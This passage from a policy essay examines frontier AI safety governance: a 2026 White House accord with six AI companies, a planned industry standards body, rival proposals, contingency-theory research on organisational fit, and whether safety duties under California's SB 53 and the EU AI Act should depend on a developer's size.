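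The UK's AI Security Institute cannot mandate safety practices. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. Its influence comes from expertise. But if the industry accepts a practice the institute helped develop, the best-practices clause in California's SB 53 could make that practice part of a legally required framework without any legislature voting on the practice.

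### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page voluntary accord on frontier models. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Under the accord, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

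1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the staff running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that problems are fixed.

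Large banks have a similar arrangement, in which one group manages a risk, others check its work, and the board oversees them all. Parts of it would be a real change for frontier developers, since most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored gave internal auditors no role. However, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the signatories were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

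In December, the companies and the White House agreed on the accord's first deadlines. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, found no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

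Of the five things a standard could specify, the accord mostly specifies internal organisation. It sets no capability threshold, no test and no limit on acceptable risk. Six companies could carry it out in full, each with its own auditor confirming that its controls work as intended, and still disagree about which models are too dangerous to release. But the signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, so more may follow.

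It is hard to say how voluntary the accord is. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported no enforcement mechanism. But the six chief executives and presidents signed it with the head of state, which involves some pressure. DiMaggio and Powell counted this kind of pressure as compulsion, which they thought organisations might feel as force, persuasion or "invitations to join in collusion". The text also leaves open whether the four steps could become law.

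Critics wanted laws immediately. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Londono (2026) was more favourable. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he called the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

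### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a permanent body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. The idea began with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who called in July for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful systems before release.

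The plan is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The comparison is somewhat generous to the plan, because a government agency supervises FINRA. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies had also wanted federal oversight, until a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA stalled the order, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would go further.

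The planned authority's four main jobs would be to support outside testing of models before deployment, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, certify auditors, and specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. The last job could do the most to make frameworks alike, since it would replace each company's own interpretation of those commitments with a shared one. Certified auditors would be useful to the signatories of the White House accord, who have to hire some.

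Some members of the working group want the authority to run tests itself, because they doubt that the US government's testing centre has the resources. Nobody has settled how the two would divide the work. The authority would also decide which models count as frontier models and therefore need assessment. 李 reports that the first round is not expected to include Meta or many developers of open models, although they could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. The possible scientific advisers include two of the people who first proposed safety frameworks: Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, whose research organisation METR grew out of.

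The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a Canadian developer outside the group, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez has an interest here because Cohere's framework came last in both METR's and SaferAI's comparisons, so a standard based on the leaders' practice would burden Cohere more than most developers. His worry is still reasonable, since a body founded, funded and staffed by three competitors could easily write standards that suit companies with their budgets and their way of releasing models.

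### Rival plans for a common standard

Other proposals would give governments a larger role. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an American proposal of November 2026, centres on a government hazard scale. A shared scale could settle disagreements such as when Microsoft rates a model High and Anthropic places the same model below its own threshold. Companies would still need comparable tests to place a model on the scale.

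Microsoft's December paper describes three layers of scrutiny, which would increase with risk: a company's own evaluation, assessment by qualified outsiders and, for the most consequential risks, tests by government. Microsoft also wants legal limits on AI research that runs without meaningful human direction, and legislation that gives governments the power to restrict other dangerous capabilities before they arrive. It wants officials to build on practices already emerging in industry while keeping authority over the requirements and the main decisions. If governments took that advice, the current practices of leading companies would shape the mandatory standard.

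Ziosi and colleagues defend leaving more to the companies, at least for now. They see SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about what works, which later rules can draw on. They call the law a first step and list decisions California still has to make, such as how detailed a framework should be. In their argument, variety serves as an experiment, which works only if someone can compare the results. If each company measures risk differently, a regulator may learn little more from five approaches than from one. The Carnegie position therefore supports varied safeguards better than varied measurement.

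### Does similarity show that a practice works?

Twelve companies have settled on capability thresholds largely because one research group's proposal reached them through a rival's example, two summits and several laws. Their agreement therefore adds little to the original argument for thresholds. It would be good evidence if each company had tried several policies before choosing them. METR doesn't believe that its own template is state of the art or that it reduces risks to acceptable levels, so a company could adopt every heading in it and still leave risks too high.

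A study of more than 2,700 American hospitals suggests what may happen as a practice spreads in this way. *Customization or Conformity?* (1997), by James Westphal, Ranjay Gulati and Stephen Shortell, examined total quality management, a family of methods in which staff measure their work, trace the causes of faults and keep improving the process. These methods had become fashionable in American hospitals by the early 1990s. Using surveys and archival records, the researchers measured how closely each hospital's mix of quality practices matched the mix that had become normal among adopters. They then compared this conformity with when the hospital had adopted the programme and what it had gained in efficiency and in legitimacy, or standing with outsiders, which they measured by the judgements of the body that accredits hospitals.

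Early adopters tended to customise the programme to their own problems, while later adopters tended to take the standard version. Hospitals that conformed more gained less efficiency but more legitimacy. Early on, hospitals with more ties to other hospitals were more likely to customise, presumably because they learned from one another what could be adapted. Once a standard version had emerged, well-connected hospitals were more likely to conform to it.

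The study can't prove that conformity caused the weaker results, because hospitals chose when to adopt, and those that waited may have had less to gain or less committed managers. Efficiency is also a different goal from preventing a catastrophe. A hospital could see within months whether its costs or delays had fallen, while a frontier developer can go for years without learning whether its biological threshold is set at the right level. This probably makes the problem worse for AI, because a company that can't observe whether a practice works has little to guide it except what respectable companies do.

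Frontier developers only partly fit the hospital pattern so far. Anthropic, the first adopter, still rewrites its policy often. Among later adopters, G42 and Microsoft covered all nine of METR's common elements, as the pattern predicts. But Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA, also late adopters, were the furthest from the common outline, and Naver made a firmer promise of regular testing than most of the leaders. These companies wrote their frameworks before SB 53 took effect, when conforming brought fewer rewards. Companies writing their first framework now have a legal checklist and a free template, and will soon have certified auditors who expect to see the usual headings.

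A framework's effect on decisions is better evidence than its resemblance to other frameworks. In one case, OpenAI paused over Astra because of a danger that its framework had named in advance. But the same framework, which had all nine common elements, had not prevented the Hugging Face breach.

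## What does contingency theory predict, and how well has it survived testing?

Contingency theorists claim that an organisation does better when its structure fits its circumstances, so they would have expected the hospitals that customised their quality programmes to gain more efficiency. But the evidence for this claim is more mixed than its popularity with managers and consultants suggests.

### From one best way to several

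In the first half of the twentieth century, writers on management looked for principles that would suit any organisation, such as a rule for how many people one manager should supervise. *Returning to the Frontier of Contingency Theory of Organizational and Institutional Designs* (Van de Ven, Ganco and Hinings, 2013) describes contingency theory as a reaction against this search for "the one best way".

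Tom Burns and G. M. Stalker (1961) studied Scottish firms that were trying to move from traditional products into electronics, where products changed quickly. They described two opposite types of firm. In a mechanistic firm, every job has fixed duties, and orders and reports travel up and down a strong hierarchy. In an organic firm, people redefine their tasks as they go, talk across departments as much as up and down, and avoid formal rules. Burns and Stalker concluded that mechanistic firms do well in stable conditions and organic firms do well in uncertain ones. Joan Woodward surveyed 100 British manufacturers and also found that structures varied widely, but she traced the differences mainly to technology. Firms that made single items to order had different structures from firms that used mass production or continuous processes.

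Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch (1967) studied how firms divide into units that work in different ways, which they called "differentiation", and how firms coordinate those units, which they called "integration". They found that firms in more uncertain markets and technologies needed more differentiation, which in turn required more integration. At a frontier developer, for example, researchers might change their plans every week while security staff follow fixed procedures. Each way of working may suit the job, but the two groups will find it harder to agree on whether a model is safe to release. A body with members from across the company, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, is one way to coordinate them.

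Jay Galbraith explained in the 1970s why uncertainty should matter so much. The less people know about a task beforehand, the more information they have to exchange while doing it. Written rules work for situations someone has foreseen. Other cases go up the hierarchy, and if there are many of them, senior managers become a bottleneck. The organisation can then reduce the information it needs to pass around, for example by giving one team everything it needs to finish a job alone. Or it can handle more information, through better reporting systems or direct contact between departments. At a frontier developer, a rule can deal with a model that fails a familiar test. It is much less useful when a model does something nobody designed a test to catch, and if that happens every week, the chief executive can't settle each case personally.

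### Two ways to define fit

Testing whether fit improves performance requires an exact definition of fit, and many early researchers avoided the problem. They showed that organisations in similar circumstances had similar structures, and assumed that these structures must work because the organisations had survived. Van de Ven and Drazin (1984), in *The Concept of Fit in Contingency Theory*, list several influential studies that did this without testing whether the structures were effective. Anyone who treats the similarity of today's safety frameworks as evidence that they work is making the same assumption.

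Researchers who do measure performance mostly define fit in one of two ways. One is as an interaction, meaning that the effect of structure on performance changes with the circumstances:

performance = a + b × structure + c × uncertainty + d × (structure × uncertainty)

The letters stand for numbers the researcher estimates from data, of which only d matters here. If d is zero, extra formalisation helps or harms every organisation equally, however uncertain its work. Burns and Stalker's argument implies that d is negative for formalisation, so rules help less, or do more harm, as uncertainty rises.

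The other definition treats fit as a distance. Each set of circumstances has an ideal structure, and performance falls as the actual structure gets further from it in either direction:

performance = a − b × (gap between actual and ideal structure)

Under this definition, an organisation can have too many rules as well as too few. When researchers measure several features of structure, they usually calculate the straight-line distance from the ideal by squaring the gap for each feature, adding the squares and taking the square root.

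### When tailoring beats a uniform rule

An invented example shows what the distance definition implies for standards. Suppose uncertainty and formalisation both run from 1 to 8, a company's ideal formalisation is 9 minus its uncertainty, and its performance is 10 minus the gap between its actual and ideal formalisation. There are two companies, one with an uncertainty of 2 and the other with 8.

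| | Company with uncertainty 2 | Company with uncertainty 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal formalisation | 7 | 1 |
| Performance with a uniform formalisation of 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Performance with perfect tailoring | 10 | 10 |
| Performance if each misjudges its uncertainty by 4 | 6 | 6 |

Perfect tailoring scores three points higher than the uniform rule. But if the first company thinks its uncertainty is 6, it will choose a formalisation of 3 and score 6, which is worse than under the uniform rule. The second company also scores 6 if it thinks its uncertainty is 4. In this example, tailoring scores higher only if the companies misjudge their uncertainty by less than three points.

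The result also depends on how different the companies are. If their uncertainties were 4 and 6, a uniform formalisation of 4 would give both a score of 9, and tailoring would score higher only if their errors were smaller than one point. In general, a uniform rule set midway between two companies scores higher than tailoring whenever each company's error is more than half the difference between them. Contingency theory can therefore be correct without justifying context-dependent practice, if companies are fairly similar or judge their own circumstances poorly.

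The choice of uniform level matters too. A formalisation level of 6 would give the companies scores of 9 and 5, with the same average as before. A regulator might reasonably worry mainly about the worst company, since a single frontier developer could cause a catastrophe, and would then prefer a level of 4.

The example assumes that each point of misfit lowers performance by a full point. If it lowered performance by only a tenth of a point, each company would lose just 0.3 points under the uniform rule, and being able to compare companies might easily be worth that loss. The size of the effect in real organisations therefore matters as much as whether it exists.

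### Tests of single features

Lawrence Mohr (1971) studied 144 work units in 13 local health departments. He expected units to be most effective if supervisors gave orders when the work was routine and involved their staff when it was not. Van de Ven and Drazin report that Mohr found no support for this. A supervisor's style alone had more effect than how well it matched the work. Johannes Pennings (1975) compared the uncertainty facing each of 40 branches of a brokerage firm with how the branch communicated and shared power. How well the two matched made little difference to morale, anxiety or production.

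These results suggest that some practices help, or harm, in much the same way everywhere. Van de Ven and Drazin, who were sympathetic to contingency theory, accepted that possibility. If true, this would favour standardising practices, at least those shown to work in very different organisations.

Other tests gave the theory a little more support. In a sample of 103 Canadian industrial firms, Pradip Khandwalla found that technology and structure were more closely related in effective firms than in ineffective ones. Van de Ven and Drazin point out that many of the differences in studies like this are not statistically significant, and that the studies can't establish that the match between technology and structure made the firms effective. Robert Dewar and James Werbel (1979) used the distance definition at credit-reporting agencies. They measured how far each department differed from the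 usual structure for its technology in formalisation, centralisation, and how closely managers watched staff and enforced rules. Only differences in the last of these were related to performance, and only to the amount of conflict, not to satisfaction. Michael Tushman's studies of research teams found support for some of the interaction definition's predictions, but not all.

Claudia Bird Schoonhoven (1981) tested the theory on operating rooms in 17 hospitals, measuring how patients fared after surgery. She found that the effect of structure depended on uncertainty, but in a more complicated way than the theory's usual wording implied. Van de Ven and colleagues count her study among those that gave the theory limited support in complex and changing organisations.

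### Tests of whole patterns

The most informative test applied several definitions of fit to the same data. Drazin and Van de Ven (1984), in *An Examination of Alternative Forms of Fit in Contingency Theory*, studied 629 work units in 60 state employment offices in California and Wisconsin. The units ran services such as job placement and unemployment insurance. Staff and supervisors answered questionnaires about the uncertainty of their work, their job satisfaction and 11 features of the unit, including its standardisation, the expertise of its staff and how it resolved conflict. The researchers measured efficiency using official records of output per full-time position, but had these figures for only 230 units. They had usable satisfaction scores for 473.

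Drazin and Van de Ven first tested each of the 11 features for interactions on both outcomes. One of the 22 tests was significant at the 5% level, which is about what chance alone would produce. They then measured how far each unit was from the usual level of each feature for its degree of uncertainty. Four of the 22 correlations between this distance and performance were significant, but all were weak and one was in the wrong direction. The researchers attributed them to chance.

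Finally, they treated the 11 features as one pattern. They took the most efficient units at low, medium and high uncertainty and averaged their features to get an ideal pattern for each level. Then they measured every unit's distance from the ideal for its own level. Units further from their ideal tended to do worse, as distance had a correlation of −0.25 with efficiency and −0.14 with satisfaction. The correlations hardly changed when they left out the units used to calculate the ideals.

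These effects are small: distance from the ideal accounted for about 6% of the variation in efficiency and 2% of the variation in satisfaction (the squared correlations). Even these figures may overstate the value of tailoring, because four of the 11 features didn't differ reliably between the three ideal patterns. On those features, a unit far from its ideal was departing from what efficient units did at every level of uncertainty, so if it performed worse, that would be evidence for common good practice rather than for tailoring.

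Burton, Lauridsen and Obel (2002), in *Return on Assets Loss from Situational and Contingency Misfits*, found clearer support among 224 small and medium-sized Danish firms. They wrote if-then rules to identify two kinds of misfit, one between a firm's structure and its circumstances and the other among the circumstances themselves. For instance, a firm whose strategy doesn't suit its market has a misfit whatever its structure. Firms with a misfit of either kind earned a lower return on assets than firms with none. To the researchers' surprise, additional misfits did not increase the loss.

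If the Danish result applies more widely, a company gains little from correcting only some of its misfits. That would be discouraging for a developer that can tailor its practice only roughly. In the invented example, though, the uniform rule leaves both companies with a gap. If all gaps did equal harm, whatever their size, tailoring on a bad estimate would do no worse than the uniform rule and might occasionally match the ideal. Burton and colleagues counted misfits but did not measure their size, so their result doesn't show whether a small gap does as much harm as a large one.

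Overall, the tests support a modest version of the theory. Organisations seem to do somewhat better when their structure as a whole suits their work. The tests give much less support to the idea that a single circumstance, such as uncertainty, determines whether a single practice, such as written procedure, will help.

### Why tests of single features may miss fit

Van de Ven and Drazin blamed the poor results partly on the methods. If most organisations have already adapted to their circumstances, a survey will contain few bad misfits, and it will be hard to see how much misfit lowers performance. In the invented example, if every company with an uncertainty of 2 had a formalisation between 6 and 8, their performance would range only from 9 to 10, and ordinary measurement errors could hide the effect of fit entirely.

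The researchers also argued that a good match on one feature can make up for a bad match on another. They illustrated this with made-up data on eight units, each with six features. Units with four features that matched their circumstances scored 4 for performance, and those with two scored 2, so the number of matches predicted performance perfectly. But four of the six features showed no connection with performance when tested one at a time.

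Anyone who scores safety frameworks element by element, as METR and SaferAI did, risks giving a point for an element that does nothing without another one, such as a threshold with no test good enough to show when a model has crossed it.

But the argument also makes contingency theory harder to refute, because a researcher who finds no effect of fit can always say that the test used the wrong pattern. Ideals taken from the best performers in a sample are also likely to favour the theory, although Drazin and Van de Ven took some care to check for this. Harold Doty, William Glick and George Huber ran a stricter test in 1993 by taking their ideals from existing theory, using two well-known classifications of organisations. According to Van de Ven and colleagues, Doty's team found no evidence for Henry Mintzberg's five types and some evidence for the four types that Raymond Miles and Charles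 Snow proposed.

The study of employment offices also showed that uniform and context-dependent practice can overlap. Drazin and Van de Ven expected head offices to control some features of a unit through "switching rules", which are the same for every unit but prescribe different structures for different kinds of work. Three of the four features they expected head offices to control, including standardisation and staff expertise, varied strongly with the uncertainty of the work. Most of the features they thought each unit controlled for itself varied less with uncertainty. Capability thresholds work in a similar way to switching rules. An industry-wide switching rule would be a standard, but it could still let practice vary with risk.

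### Practices that depend on one another

A company can also tailor its practices too finely. In studies of manufacturers and airlines in the 1970s, John Child found that the firms that performed well kept their structures internally consistent, even when this made them somewhat less suited to their environment. The weaker firms had tried to respond to several demands at once and ended up with arrangements that clashed. Khandwalla and Danny Miller found much the same in other firms.

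Nicolaj Siggelkow used the case of the clothing company Liz Claiborne to show that changing one practice can do harm unless managers also adjust the practices that depend on it. In the 1980s, the company did not let shops reorder items. That allowed it to spend little on distribution and information systems and to buy from many small suppliers in East Asia, despite their long delivery times. In the 1990s, managers began to accept reorders and promised delivery within two weeks, but paid too little attention to how the rest of the business worked. Unsold stock piled up, and the company had to write off much of the stock's value.

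A standard could have the same effect. Suppose a new rule gives a small developer's safety lead a veto over releases, but the company has no independent testers and one executive sets both the safety lead's pay and the release date. The veto might then do little except make a release look safer than it is.

Daniel Levinthal and Massimo Warglien (1999) used a model from evolutionary biology to show when a universal best practice is possible. In the model, each possible design for an organisation is a point on a landscape, and the height of the point is how well that design performs. If the features of a design hardly affect one another, the landscape has one smooth peak, and organisations that improve each feature separately will all reach the same best design. If the features affect one another strongly, there are many peaks, and an organisation on one of them may have to get worse before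 it can reach a higher one. This suggests that standardisation suits practices whose value depends little on the rest of the company. Encryption of unreleased model weights is probably such a practice, while the veto in the example is not.

### Objections and Donaldson's replies

Lex Donaldson, whom Van de Ven and colleagues call the guardian of contingency theory, has defended it for decades. He describes a cycle he calls structural adaptation to regain fit. An organisation's circumstances change, perhaps because it has grown, and its structure no longer suits them. Performance falls until managers change the structure, then recovers.

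Child objected in 1972 that this kind of account gives too little weight to leaders' choices. Leaders have their own aims and some power over their markets, and a profitable firm can keep a structure that costs it money. Donaldson replied that choice mostly affects timing, because managers can delay a change only until mounting losses force them to make it.

Child's objection seems stronger for frontier developers than for most companies, because a developer chooses how fast to train and release models, and this affects how uncertain its risks are. If a standard prescribed looser procedures where risks were more uncertain, a company could qualify for them by moving faster. A regulator might do better to limit how far a company can add to its own uncertainty than to adjust the rules to match it.

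Critics have argued that several structures can work equally well in the same circumstances (equifinality). Drazin and Van de Ven thought this was plain from everyday experience, though they did not test it. Donaldson disliked the idea of a few equally good types. He saw fit as a continuous line, with a best level of structure for each level of size or uncertainty. If the critics are right, equifinality gives little support to either standardised or context-dependent frameworks. Companies with different structures could be equally safe, but a regulator could also make one of the good structures compulsory without losing much beyond the cost of switching.

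Circumstances can also conflict. Child described a large organisation in a changing market, which could limit its written rules to stay adaptable or add more to cope with its size. A large frontier developer faces the same choice. Donaldson answered that the effects of fits and misfits add up, so a company can look for the structure with the smallest total loss. The Danish study is some evidence against this, because additional misfits did not increase the loss there.

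Lastly, the causes may run the other way. A company's structure can affect its circumstances, or at least what it knows about them. A developer that runs few tests will meet few surprises and may conclude that its risks are well understood. Success can also come before fit, since a profitable company can afford to reorganise. Donaldson pointed to large corporations that moved into new products and later reorganised into separate divisions, which is the order the theory predicts. He also argued that success leads to growth and growth to new misfits, so a survey taken at one time would understate the benefits of fit. Both arguments are plausible, but they don't rule out the other explanations for results such as the Danish ones.

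### The theory's decline

Research on contingency theory has shrunk since the 1980s. Van de Ven and colleagues reproduce a count showing that use of the phrase "organization design" and its variants in books rose from the 1950s to the mid-1980s and then mostly fell. They say that researchers had oversimplified the theory by treating fit as fixed and testing features one at a time. In their reading, the early evidence was good for fairly simple and stable jobs and organisations, but much weaker for complex and changing ones. Frontier developers are clearly complex and changing, so the weaker evidence is what applies to them.

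They still want to revive contingency theory, which they define as any claim that one factor changes the effect of another. By that definition, the theory is almost certainly true of frontier developers. The value of a classifier, for example, depends on whether outsiders can download the model's weights. But a regulator can't use such a broad claim to decide which other practices should vary or by how much.

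Shenkar and Ellis (2022) write in *The Rise and Fall of Structural Contingency Theory* that the theory seemed "to have disappeared from the scholarly stage". They examine several possible causes, including weak empirical support, little practical use, better rival theories, the scattering of its researchers and the rise of business strategy as a subject. The last two have nothing to do with whether the theory is correct, so its decline is only weak evidence against it.

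Henk Volberda and colleagues (2012) combined contingency theory with research on conformity by comparing how well firms fit their practical circumstances with how well they fit the expectations of regulators, professions and leading firms. Van de Ven and colleagues report that both kinds of fit were related to performance and reinforced each other, but that departing from others' expectations harmed performance less than departing from what circumstances required. This favours tailoring when a company must choose between a practice that suits its circumstances and one that others expect. A frontier developer has less freedom to tailor, because the law increasingly requires it to take account of what the rest of the industry does.

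### Performance is rarely safety

Most of these researchers measured output, profit, morale or satisfaction, and few measured harm. Schoonhoven's study of surgery is one exception. Another is *Organizational Determinants of Services Quality and Cost of Care in Hospitals*, which uses patient records from 17 hospitals to study how organisation affects the services patients receive, the cost of their care and their outcomes.

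The choice of measure matters because the best structure for output may not be the best for safety. Flexible teams with few written rules might develop new products faster but also skip more checks. If so, evidence that loose structures suit uncertain work could show only that they make it faster. A frontier developer that cited Burns and Stalker to justify informal safety procedures would be relying on research into how firms adapt to new products.

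Hospitals can count deaths and complications, but AI catastrophes would be too rare to test contingency theory in the same way. If a badly chosen structure doubled a company's chance of causing a catastrophe from 1% to 2% a year, a dozen badly organised companies would cause 1.2 catastrophes on average over five years, compared with 0.6 for a dozen well-organised ones. A researcher couldn't reliably distinguish the two groups by their records. Less serious incidents are more common and could provide more data, but only if companies record them in comparable ways.

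The lack of data is also a problem for Donaldson's account of how organisations correct themselves. In his cycle, managers change a structure because they see performance fall. A factory with the wrong structure loses money and its managers eventually notice, but a frontier developer with the wrong structure for safety might keep growing, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

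## Should safety practice depend on a company's size?

Size has one of the strongest known links to how an organisation works. The best-known evidence comes from the Aston group, Birmingham researchers who measured structure rather than sorting firms into types such as mechanistic and organic. In 1968, Pugh, Hickson and colleagues published data on 52 English organisations, using 64 scales to describe five dimensions of structure.

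Two of the dimensions, specialisation and formalisation, matter most for safety frameworks. Specialisation is how finely an organisation divides its work, which the group measured by counting specialised functions and assessing how narrow each person's role was. Formalisation is how far an organisation writes down its rules, procedures and decisions. The group interviewed key people in each organisation and turned their answers into scores (Wagner, 2021, *Dimensional research on organization structure*). An organisation could score high on one dimension and low on another. Organisations with more written procedures tended to be slightly less centralised, perhaps because managers who have set rules can leave more decisions to others.

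Pugh, Hickson and colleagues (1969), in *The Context of Organization Structures*, then looked for what predicted these scores in 46 organisations. Size and technology together had a correlation of 0.75 with a combined measure of specialisation, standardisation and formalisation, accounting for about 56% of its variation. They evidently predict an organisation's structure much better than fit predicts its performance, since fit accounted for about 6% of the variation in efficiency in the study of employment offices.

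Other researchers found much the same. Marsden, Cook and Kalleberg (1994), in *Organizational Structures*, found strong differences between large and small American organisations even after adjusting for unions, the complexity of their surroundings and whether they belonged to a larger firm. Agarwal (1977), in *Size-Structure Relationship*, surveyed 168 American life insurance companies and estimated how their structure changed with the number of employees:

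management levels = 0.36 + 0.69 × ln(employees)

functional divisions = −1.21 + 2.22 × ln(employees)

Here, ln is the natural logarithm, which rises by the same amount each time the number of employees doubles. The equations imply that an insurer with 50 employees has about three management levels and seven divisions, while one with 5,000 has about six levels and eighteen divisions. If the number of safety committees and reports also grows more slowly than the number of employees, a small company will have more of them per employee than a large one, even if it has fewer in total.

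### Does more structure help?

The Aston results describe how large organisations work but do not show whether the extra structure helps. *Structure and Performance* (Dalton, Fielding and colleagues, 1978) reviewed six studies of size and performance from the previous decade. Five found no association, and the sixth found that larger psychiatric departments spent more per patient per day. Only three used hard measures such as costs or test scores, and none measured safety.

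Wagner combined 346 correlations from 155 articles and found that many of the links between formalisation, specialisation and other dimensions of organisational structure had weakened since the late twentieth century. A regulator therefore can't assume that a large developer with many specialists also has thorough written procedures.

There is still a good reason for large companies to write more down. Dalton and colleagues describe William Ouchi's distinction between controlling behaviour, by watching how people work, and controlling output, by measuring what they produce. Ouchi found that large organisations were more likely to set up measures of output. The head of research at a 50-person AI developer might see most of the important work in person, while the chief executive of a 5,000-person company has to rely on reports and test scores. But watching people work helps only if the manager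 understands how the work leads to the result. Nobody can reliably predict which abilities a training run will produce, so a small developer still has to test its models, however closely it supervises its staff.

Small companies may also benefit from more structure than they tend to choose. Burns and Stalker's argument suggests that a new firm in a turbulent market should keep its organisation loose. Sine, Mitsuhashi and Kirsch (2006), in *Revisiting burns and stalker*, tested this on new internet ventures between 1996 and 2001, a period that included the dot-com boom and crash. They expected more structure to help these ventures because of what the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe called the liability of newness. People in a new organisation have no established routines and must work out their jobs as they go, often with colleagues they hardly know.

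Sine and colleagues found that new ventures performed better when their founding teams' roles were more formal and more specialised, and when they had higher administrative intensity, which is roughly the share of a venture's people who do administrative work. This need not contradict Burns and Stalker, who studied established firms, which may have too many rules for a changing market. New ventures may have too few rules to do well in any market.

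The finding is limited evidence about AI safety because the study, like most research on fit, measured business performance. Experienced or well-funded founders might also be more likely both to define everyone's job and to succeed, in which case the structure would deserve less of the credit. But the finding weakens the claim that a young company must stay informal to survive. Naming one person to run the safety tests and another to approve releases adds a modest amount of structure, roughly the kind that seems to have helped these ventures.

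### How the laws define a small developer

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework. Smaller ones must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report serious incidents. However, the law's fines, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers.

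The EU's AI Act has no revenue threshold. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer then has the same basic duties whatever its size. The Act calls for simpler ways for small companies to comply, and the Code of Practice lets them ask the EU's AI Office for support, for example in arranging outside evaluation. The EU tries to make the duties easier for small companies to meet, whereas California exempts them from the most important one.

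Anthropic is closer to the EU's approach. In a footnote to its recommendations for the industry, it asks whoever decides which developers must submit safety analyses to "spare smaller AI developers from unnecessary compliance burden". It also suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so that a company need not write a new one for every release. Anthropic doesn't define "smaller" or "unnecessary" in the footnote. The recommendations themselves depend on what a model can do and how people use it, and are no less strict for smaller companies.

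Any rule that varies with size needs a measure of size, and different measures can rank companies differently. Among Agarwal's insurers, staff numbers, assets and premium income were so closely correlated (0.88 or more) that any of them would do. But in a British sample that mixed several industries, John Child found a correlation of only 0.31 between staff numbers and net assets. Frontier developers are also a mixed group, including a chip maker, a search company and several start-ups. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without a product to sell. With so little revenue, a company like that could train a model well above California's computing threshold and have no duty to publish a framework. Because the law uses the previous year's revenue, a company that grew from $50 million to $1 billion in a year would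 also have no such duty until the following year.

Computing power is a better guide to danger than revenue, but thresholds based on it can miss efficient developers. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text), with 37 billion of the model's parameters active at a time. A common rule of thumb is to multiply these two numbers together and then by six, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Yet DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and in January 2025 R1 came close to OpenAI's best released reasoning model on several mathematics and coding tests.

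The EU can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definitions in SB 53. In their Carnegie report on the law, Scott Singer and colleagues list which companies it should cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

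Size is also a poor guide to which companies have thorough frameworks. Magic, a small start-up, covered more of METR's common elements than NVIDIA did, and SaferAI scored Anthropic well above Amazon and Microsoft, which employ far more people. However, 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, which METR has listed as signatories of the Seoul commitments without a framework, are all much smaller than Google or Microsoft. METR has drafted a separate example framework for companies that are still behind the frontier, so a small developer doesn't have to start from nothing or copy one Google wrote for itself.

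### Fifty people and a frontier model

The main objection to lighter rules for small companies is that harm depends on what a model can do, and a small company's model can be as capable as a large company's. Suppose a company with 50 employees trains a model as capable as one from a rival with 5,000, and both companies offer their models online. Without safeguards, either model would double a novice's chance of making a biological weapon, regardless of how many people its developer employs.

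The small company might reply that it has far fewer users. Suppose it has 1% of the two companies' combined users, and that 100 people a year try to get help with a weapon. The large company's safeguards stop 99% of them, while the small company, which has lighter duties, has safeguards that stop only half.

| How the 100 people choose a model | Number who get help |
|---|---|
| In proportion to ordinary users, with lighter safeguards at the small company | About 1.5 |
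| All go to the small company, with lighter safeguards there | 50 |
| In any way, with equally strong safeguards at both companies | 1 |

The exemption adds about half a person a year if would-be attackers choose a model as ordinary users do, and 49 if they look for the weakest safeguards. The real number is probably in between, since some attackers will be lazy or badly informed, but news of an easily misused model tends to spread. If the small company releases its weights for anyone to download, its share of users is even less useful to a regulator, because other companies and individuals can run the model too.

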